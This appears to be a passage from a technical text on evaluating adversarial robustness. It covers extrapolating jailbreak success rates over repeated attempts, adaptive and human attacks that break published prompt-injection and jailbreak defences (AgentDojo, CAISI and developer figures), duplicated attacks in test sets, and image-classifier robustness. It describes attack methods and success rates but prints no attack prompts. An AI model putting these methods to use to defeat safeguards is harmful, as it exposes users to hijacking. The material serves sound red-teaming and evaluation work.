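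$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}(N) = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the share of unbroken goals therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts, and the exponent $a$ sets the speed. A small $a$ means that many goals have a tiny chance of success, so the rate rises slowly. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, which contradicts its own formula.)

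The pattern doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a power law appears if and only if the density of success probabilities behaves like a power of the probability near zero. This also explains an exception in earlier jailbreak data, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. That model had no group of very hard requests, and every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

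### Working an extrapolation

The leading constant cancels if the evaluator anchors the curve at a measured rate after $n$ attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \mathrm{ASR}(n)\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a} .$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of goals within 100 attempts, and the fitted exponent is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts should multiply the share of unbroken goals by $(100/1000)^{0.4}$, or about 0.398, which reduces it from 40% to about 16% and raises the success rate to 84%. The predicted success rate would be 80% with an exponent of 0.3 and 87% with 0.5. By the same formula, reaching 95% with an exponent of 0.4 would take about 18,000 attempts per goal.

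Feng and colleagues find the exponent by counting the successes for each goal and choosing the $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most likely. Treating each goal's observed share of successes as its true probability would be simpler, but it can underestimate the risk from rare successes. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The simpler method would then predict that no attempt will ever succeed, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

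The tests covered three attacks, two models and two judges, using 159 HarmBench requests. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Its average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its detailed results agree with the 1.66 in the abstract. In six combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which made large errors unlikely. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points. The largest error was 6.05 points, when the method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

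The ranking of two attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than Text Augmentation on the first attempt, but Text Augmentation was ahead by the fifteenth. The fitted distributions imply first-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for Text Augmentation. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 75% and 93%. Text Augmentation's success rate rose faster with more attempts, as reflected in its larger fitted exponent (0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM). As with robustness curves that cross, a ranking needs a stated budget, which here is the number of attempts. A plot of success rate against the number of attempts is more useful than the rate at any single number.

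### Where the extrapolation can fail

The independence assumption suits an attacker who makes many separate attempts at once. The formula would underestimate the success rate if the attacker learns from each response and becomes more likely to succeed with every try. It would overestimate the rate if the provider blocks the account after a few suspicious requests.

Some goals may also be impossible to achieve. Under a Beta distribution, every goal breaks with enough attempts, so the predicted rate approaches 100% even if a filter reliably stops 10% of the requests and the true rate can never exceed 90%. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula with a fixed share of unbreakable goals, but an evaluator who sees 100 failures on a goal can't tell whether its chance of success is zero or one in a thousand.

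The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) challenges the fixed exponent, which drifted as the number of attempts grew in tests on open models with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. A log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard prompts than a Beta distribution, predicts such a drift. Success rates would then rise faster at large $N$ than a fixed exponent implies. Consistent with this, the prediction errors that Feng and colleagues found were more often underestimates. Their tests covered a tenfold extrapolation, so predicting the success rate at 100,000 attempts from 100, a thousandfold extrapolation, would go well beyond the evidence.

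The fitted probabilities also include the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000 at random, a goal on which the model never complies still has about a 63% chance of counting as a success after 1,000 attempts. One of the two judges in these tests, the HarmBench classifier, did little better than guessing on the difficult responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The small prediction errors show that the method can forecast how often a judge will report success. To forecast how often the model will really comply, evaluators also have to check a sample of the flagged responses by hand, including some that appeared only after many attempts.

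## Adaptive and human attackers in tests of language models

Predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from the first 100 assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method. Real attackers change their method when it fails, so a test result also depends on who or what writes the attacks. Evaluators can use a fixed set of prompts, an automated search that revises its attacks based on the target's responses, or human attackers.

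| Source of attacks | Strength | Cost for each new target | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Usually the weakest, especially once developers have trained against them | One response per prompt | Anyone can rerun the same prompts |
| Automated search | Much stronger | Hundreds of queries per goal, plus calls to the models that write and grade the attacks | Others can rerun the code but will get different attacks |
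| People | The strongest in tests from 2025 | Wages or prizes | Nobody can repeat a contest exactly |

A fixed set of attack prompts gives every model the same inputs, which allows a paired test. It also lets a developer quickly check whether a new version has become vulnerable to old attacks again. But a low success rate on old prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who studies its current defence.

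### Twelve defences tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which retests 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers tested prompt injection mostly on AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent does everyday tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. In their search attack, a language model proposes eight attacks at a time and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The first model then sees a selection of past attempts with their scores and tries again, for up to 800 queries per scenario. Against other defences, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement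 learning, rewarding it for attacks that scored well.

| Defence | How it works | Test | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| RPO | Added instructions | HarmBench | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | HarmBench | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Forcing a set phrase | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | AgentDojo | 96% |
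| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | AgentDojo | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Switching the model's task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden check | AgentDojo | 95% |

The researchers warn that these numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses" and that they did not set out to rank the defences. They kept the test from each defence's original paper where they could, and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. Making a model print a set phrase is a different goal from making an agent send someone's files to a stranger, so 100% for StruQ and 96% for MetaSecAlign don't show which is weaker.

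The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because the researchers ran the same search on the same 80 scenarios. The table below shows some of the results for agents based on GPT-5 Mini. Its last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
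|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it can't be used to tell whether any of the defences help. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by 26 points, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Spotlighting lowered it by 28 points, more than sampling error would explain, without such a drop in completed tasks. On the three other models tested, Spotlighting made almost no difference, and the search still succeeded 99% of the time. The researchers expect that running several searches in parallel per scenario would succeed against GPT-5 Mini more often too, since single runs vary a lot.

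### Automated search against people

The same researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants. The contest therefore shows that a crowd found attacks that one search missed, but not that a typical expert is better than the software. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The automated attackers used models from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

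The contest also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter. The share was higher with the defence than without it in 17 of the 30 pairings of a model and a defence. A filter that only blocks suspicious text can't make the same attack more likely to work, so contestants must have submitted different attacks in the two cases. The scoring rewarded short attacks, and people who had found one that worked kept trimming and resubmitting it. The 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, for example, probably include many versions of a few ideas.

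### The US government's hijacking test

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so the gain didn't depend on details of the office environment.

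Repeated attempts raised the average success rate further, from 57% with one attempt to 80% after 25, across five malicious goals. As with jailbreaks, the chance of success per attempt probably varied widely from case to case. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would succeed practically every time.

Averaging attack success rates over different goals can hide the worst risks. CAISI tested five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and attacks often succeeded in running the program. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each goal separately.

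According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people in a later public contest made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. With an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, a single success doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones, but the number of successes still differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A fixed test set collected from a weak model may therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is.

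### What a test report should state

A success rate means little unless the reader knows the attacker's access, effort and number of attempts, whether the attacker adapted, and which safeguards were active. The table shows how much each of these changed a measured rate. The last row comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report Anthropic published with the model, as cited in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

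| Condition | Comparison | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, without and with full knowledge of the defence | 76% to 95% |
| Effort | Best single contestant, and all contestants together | 75% to 100% |
| Attempts | 1 and 25 attempts in CAISI's test | 57% to 80% |
| Adaptation | Existing attacks, and attacks developed for the model | 11% to 81% |
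| Safeguards | Opus 4.8 browser agent with and without them | 0.5% to 31.5% |

"Adaptive" can mean that the attacker knew the defence or that the attacker revised the attack after each response, so the report should specify which applies, or whether both do. It should also include the counting rule and the judge's error rates.

### Figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers publish prompt-injection results in several forms. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from VentureBeat and the GPT-5.6 figure from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

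| Model, 2026 | Target of the attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent using a graphical interface | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent | 31.5% per attempt | 0.5% per attempt |

OpenAI reported in August that instructions hidden in material GPT-5.6 Sol processes as an agent succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. OpenAI used its own test environments, and its attacks and tasks differed from Anthropic's, so the figure doesn't show whether Sol is more or less robust than Opus 4.8. Sol would appear about eight times as robust when compared with Anthropic's figure without safeguards, but less robust when compared with the figure with safeguards.

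Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better. The August results for GPT-5.6 include attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. If a developer also trains its models to resist such an attacker, a low success rate may partly reflect training against that attacker's particular methods.

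Google describes a similar approach to automated attacks in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, which explains that its attacks are as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about a system's susceptibility. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases in tests of defences for Gemini 2.0. Adaptation therefore usually helped the attacker, but 16 of 24 isn't an attack success rate and can't be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

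Developers' reports from autumn 2026 also cover robustness. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison between two OpenAI models doesn't show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini on prompt injection.

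An outside test that treats all models alike is a better basis for ranking them. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the 13-model contest. Such a benchmark has to keep adding new attacks, or developers will gradually train their models to resist the old ones.

A report of zero successful attacks should also state the sample size. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 environments. By the 3/n rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar environments.

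### Hours to a first success

Evaluators can report how much work a first success takes, in queries, money or expert hours, instead of a success rate. Effort matters to a company that wants to deter casual attackers, and it can distinguish between two models that both fail eventually. *The Attacker Moves Second* takes the stricter view that a system isn't truly secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors, and it allows the attacker large computing resources. But it also says that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, which is a reason to measure effort as well.

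The number of queries is a poor measure for comparing human and automated attacks. A person may spend ten minutes on an attempt that a program makes in seconds, so the program may finish sooner even if it needs more queries. Expert hours are also an imperfect measure, because people differ in skill and learn from earlier targets. They also cover only the first discovery of an attack, and the next person may need only a minute if someone publishes it.

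As with query counts for black-box attacks, averaging only the successes can mislead. Suppose five experts each have ten hours, and three of them succeed after 2, 3 and 6 hours. The successful attempts took 3.7 hours on average, but the median for all five experts is 6 hours. If a better defence stops the expert who took 6 hours, the average over successes falls to 2.5 hours, as if the model had become easier to break. The GPT-5 Mini medians also leave out failures. With Prompt Sandwiching, the median fell from 58 queries to 38 even though the search succeeded less often.

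If nobody succeeds, the 3/n rule also applies when n is the number of hours, assuming the expected number of successes per hour stays constant. After 60 hours without a success, the true rate could be as high as one success every 20 hours. If experts get better with practice, assuming a constant rate makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

An attacker can succeed many times with only a few different ideas. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (November 2026) reported on *PIPETTE*, a study of this problem that compares two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. With the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

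The researchers then retrained models on each collection and attacked them with three methods they hadn't trained on. The table gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40 under the most successful of the three:

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 5 (12.5%) | 6 (15.0%) |
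| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (25.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 8 (20.0%) | 6 (15.0%) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four cases, but two of those three differences amount to only one or two tasks. Even the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about ±21 points if we treat the two results as separate samples. Zorz says the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. The results show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but there are too few results to show that it makes the defence worse.

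To look for repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies and had a model grade, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine checks. A third attacker, which earned an extra reward for new strategies, reached about 0.6. The measure is imperfect, because PISmith's score sometimes fell as its collection grew, even though adding attacks can't remove a strategy. Both older attackers already had rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, which an attacker can produce without changing its strategy.

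*PIPETTE* deals mainly with training, but repetition distorts test sets too. Suppose 910 of 1,000 test prompts are rewordings of one strategy, and nine other strategies have 10 prompts each. If a model resists the first strategy and fails on all the others, the attack success rate is only 9%, although nine of the ten strategies work. If the model fails only on the first, the rate is 91%.

Near-duplicates also make the result look more precise than it is. If the prompts come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $r$, then $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

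$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For 1,000 prompts in ten groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 20. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is then about ±22 points instead of ±3. Evaluators should therefore group the prompts by strategy, report the success rate for each group, and state how many groups there are.

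## What attack results say about the network

Attack results can also help explain how a network makes its decisions. For an image classifier, the smallest successful change shows how close the image lies to the decision boundary and how steeply the network's scores change on the way there. Many such changes together can show which patterns the network relies on. These inferences all depend on the attack, because it may not find the smallest change.

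### Margins and Lipschitz constants

The minimal distance from an image to an adversarial example is a margin in the space of images. Another margin, $g(x)$, is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. A large $g(x)$ doesn't imply a large minimal distance, since multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes $g(x)$ without changing the distance.

Dividing the lead by the distance shows how steep the network is. The local Lipschitz constant $K$ is the fastest rate at which $g$ changes per unit of distance within some region. Suppose the region contains both an image $x$ and an adversarial example $x+\delta$. The network misclassifies $x+\delta$, so $g(x+\delta) \le 0$, and therefore

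$$g(x) \;\le\; g(x) - g(x+\delta) \;\le\; K\,\|\delta\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K \;\ge\; \frac{g(x)}{\|\delta\|} .$$

For the linear classifier with score $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1$, the point (1, 0.5) has a lead of 2 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.4. That gives $K \ge 5$, which is exactly the length of the weight vector. A weaker attack that found only a change of length 0.5 would give $K \ge 4$, which is less informative but still true. (CLEVER goes the other way, from an estimate of $K$ to a bound on the distance.)

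The bound holds even if the gradients are useless or all zero. If a black-box attack overturns a large lead with a tiny change to the input, the scores must change steeply somewhere between the original input and the changed one. Because $K$ grows with the logits, comparing it between networks makes sense only after putting their logits on a common scale.

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced an early score for whole networks. They divided the distance DeepFool moved each image by the image's norm, then averaged the results. Dividing by the norm makes the score unitless, but it also makes a bright image look less robust than a dark one at the same distance from the boundary.

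Distances for single images also show where a network is weak. An evaluator can group them by class, or run targeted attacks to find which pairs of classes are closest. Each CIFAR-10 class has only 1,000 test images, so the robust accuracy for one class has a margin of error of up to about 3 percentage points. A short distance from cats to dogs may also reflect how alike the animals look, so it helps to compare the same pair in a second network.

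### Curvature

One gradient describes the slope at a single point. To see how the slope changes, the evaluator can measure the loss or the lead at three points along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$\frac{g(x+hv) - 2g(x) + g(x-hv)}{h^2} .$$

For the score $4 - x^2$ at $x = 1$, a step of $h = 0.5$ gives $(1.75 - 6 + 3.75)/0.25 = -2$. The negative sign means the lead shrinks faster than the gradient predicts, which is why DeepFool overshot the boundary in this example. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and $h$ has to be large enough to span many pieces.

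The lead is worth measuring both along the attack direction and across it. If it falls in a nearly straight line along the attack direction and hardly changes across it, the boundary is probably close to flat there. Sudden jumps in every direction, as in the k-winners-take-all network, suggest that the gradients are misleading.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied curvature inside the network. An activation function is the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input, such as ReLU. They used functions whose sharpest bend they could adjust, and found the highest robust accuracy when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. The pattern held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with three kinds of adversarial training. These are results for one small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 under AutoAttack:

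| Activation function | Maximum second derivative | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mish | 0.36 | 48.75% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 43.11% |
| Swish with an adjustable bend | 7 | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% |

The gain of 3 points over GELU is larger than the sampling error for 10,000 images, but Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once. The second derivative also doesn't fully explain the results, since ELU bends more sharply than GELU but does much worse.

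Their explanation is that too little curvature limits what the network can express, while too much makes the loss surface sharp. The first claim is doubtful, because a network with ordinary Swish can compute exactly the same function as one with the sharper version if the weights and biases before each activation are 14 times larger and the weights after it are 14 times smaller. The difference must therefore come from how training proceeds. For the second claim, they measured how sharply the loss changes with the weights in networks without adversarial training, which doesn't show how sharply it changes with the image.

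### Predictive patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of the tiny image changes that fool a network exploit patterns that really do predict the label. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ over images $x$ is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image.

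Suppose one feature averages 0.5 in the first class and −0.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign predicts the class correctly 84% of the time. A second feature averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and its sign is correct more than 99.99% of the time. A network trained only for accuracy will rely mostly on the second feature. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.04 lowers the first feature's accuracy to 82% but makes the second feature almost always wrong.

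To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network would put each one in a chosen wrong class. They then labelled each image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

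| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% |
| Altered, with wrong classes chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong label, so the network must have learned the right answers from the small changes. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could explain a little of the accuracy with random labels, but not the result in the last row.

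The same idea may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks share fragile patterns. However, five architectures are a small sample.

### Shared weaknesses and quirks of one network

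Some adversarial examples do not exploit such a pattern. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and found that a network trained on them learned nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on ordinary adversarial examples with random labels gave 62.0% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for the non-transferring kind.

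They then measured how common this kind is. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output for the original image and the altered one. A score of 1 means that the copies find the two as different as ordinary images from the two classes, and a score near 0 means that they barely notice the change. The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.1:

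| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited quirks of that one network at small budgets, but almost none did at larger budgets. However, Crawford and colleagues used PGD, which doesn't look for the smallest change that fools the network. So even if an attack could fool the network on an image by exploiting a quirk at 1/255, the attack on that image at 8/255 may be counted as one on shared patterns.

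Attacks on quirks are also fragile. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes undid about 86% of a set of non-transferring examples, while 95% of ordinary ones survived. The loss around the fragile examples had a narrow minimum, so Crawford and colleagues tried Sharpness-Aware Minimization, a training method that favours flat minima. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. A larger minimal distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has fewer quirks, sturdier patterns or both.

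Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust patterns are useful in general. They extracted robust and non-robust patterns from ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, then trained new networks on each set with four methods, three of which don't use labels. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the method's accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust patterns and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because the Ilyas experiments tested networks that learn from labels.

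The two kinds of pattern may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the patterns used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. The overlap between the two kinds of pattern could explain this weak result, and Crawford and colleagues found signs that the new network had gone back to fragile patterns.

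A network that relies on fragile patterns also tends to leak less of its training data. Some attackers try to reconstruct the faces a network was trained on. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found that, across three defences against this attack, robust accuracy closely predicted the reconstruction rate ($R^2$ = 0.95), and less robust networks leaked less. Three defences alone would be weak evidence, but training a network to prefer non-robust features also cut reconstruction from 84% to 6.5%.

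### Scaling up image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

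where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. More parameters shrink the first term and more images the second, but nothing removes $E$. ($B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images.)

The fitted curves informed the design of the network that leads RobustBench's ℓ∞ list, with 73.71% robust accuracy. They also showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for an earlier one with 267 million parameters and the same training compute.

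Even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data, the curves level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what the record network used. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, and a better training method could change the curves.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members label the 2,629 altered images that the record network got wrong. The labellers were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now clearly showed something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

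A perturbation within the customary budget of 8/255 therefore doesn't always preserve the true class, although the definition of an adversarial example assumes that it does. Risse and colleagues had found that existing images of different classes are much farther apart than that, but an attack can create an image that isn't in the data set. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human figure comes from three people and from images designed to fool one network rather than people.

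*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible changes to larger photographs, such as overlaid geometric patterns. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters. These figures don't separate the effects of data and model size, because larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59). They also provide little information about minimal distances, because no attack searched for the worst change to each image.

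### Scaling up language models

Increasing size alone improves robustness less reliably in language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked text classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller.

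Adversarial training helped models of every size, but the attacker kept the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to maintain the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation needed to jailbreak half of a set of 200 harmful requests. GCG searches for a string of characters using the model's gradients, while JailBroken tries ready-made templates. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models, in trillions of operations per request:

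| Model size | GCG, cost | GCG, success after 10 queries | JailBroken, cost | JailBroken, success after 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold, mostly because the model is about 15 times larger. The compute for JailBroken rose only 2.8 times, partly because the total includes a judge model whose size never changes. The success rates are easier to interpret, and they show a real gain in robustness against GCG but little against templates.

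Giving a model more time to reason can also help, but apparently only if it is already fairly robust. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that longer reasoning had protected an OpenAI model against many text jailbreaks, while altered images still fooled it 39% of the time, down from 46%. In their own tests, they told models that read images to ignore any text in the picture, then used PGD to make them obey that text. After 100 steps, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 13.5 to 21.2 on a model with extensive adversarial training. On a model with none, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9, so the instruction didn't help. They ran each test only twice, but saw the same pattern when they made the image-reading part of a reasoning model more robust.

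### What else can cause a difference

Before attributing a difference in attack results to the networks' robustness, an evaluator has to rule out several other causes.

A model's accuracy without an attack affects its results under attack. A small model that often misclassifies reviews will also misclassify altered ones, so Howe and colleagues count only inputs that the model got right before the attack. That removes the original errors but leaves each model with a different set of inputs, and a weak model's set may contain mostly easy ones. Using only inputs that every model gets right means the models are compared on the same set.

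Distances also depend on the number of pixels. Suppose a network first averages each block of two by two pixels and then works exactly like an older network on smaller images. An attacker has to make the old change to all four pixels in each block. The ℓ∞ distance stays the same, the ℓ2 distance doubles and the ℓ1 distance quadruples, although the classifier has learned nothing new. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every distance except ℓ0 by 255.

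A network trained against ℓ∞ changes has an advantage in an ℓ∞ test, so its result partly reflects how well the test matches its training. The attack may also suit one network better than another. If a stronger attack changes the measured gap between two networks, the original gap was at least partly due to the first attack.

### Is robustness one property?

A network that does well against one attack often does not do well against others. Scionis and colleagues point out that an image model that withstands changes spread over the whole picture may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model with a version given extra safety training, and found that which one was more robust depended on the attack. One of the attacks, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal.

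| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on the safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |

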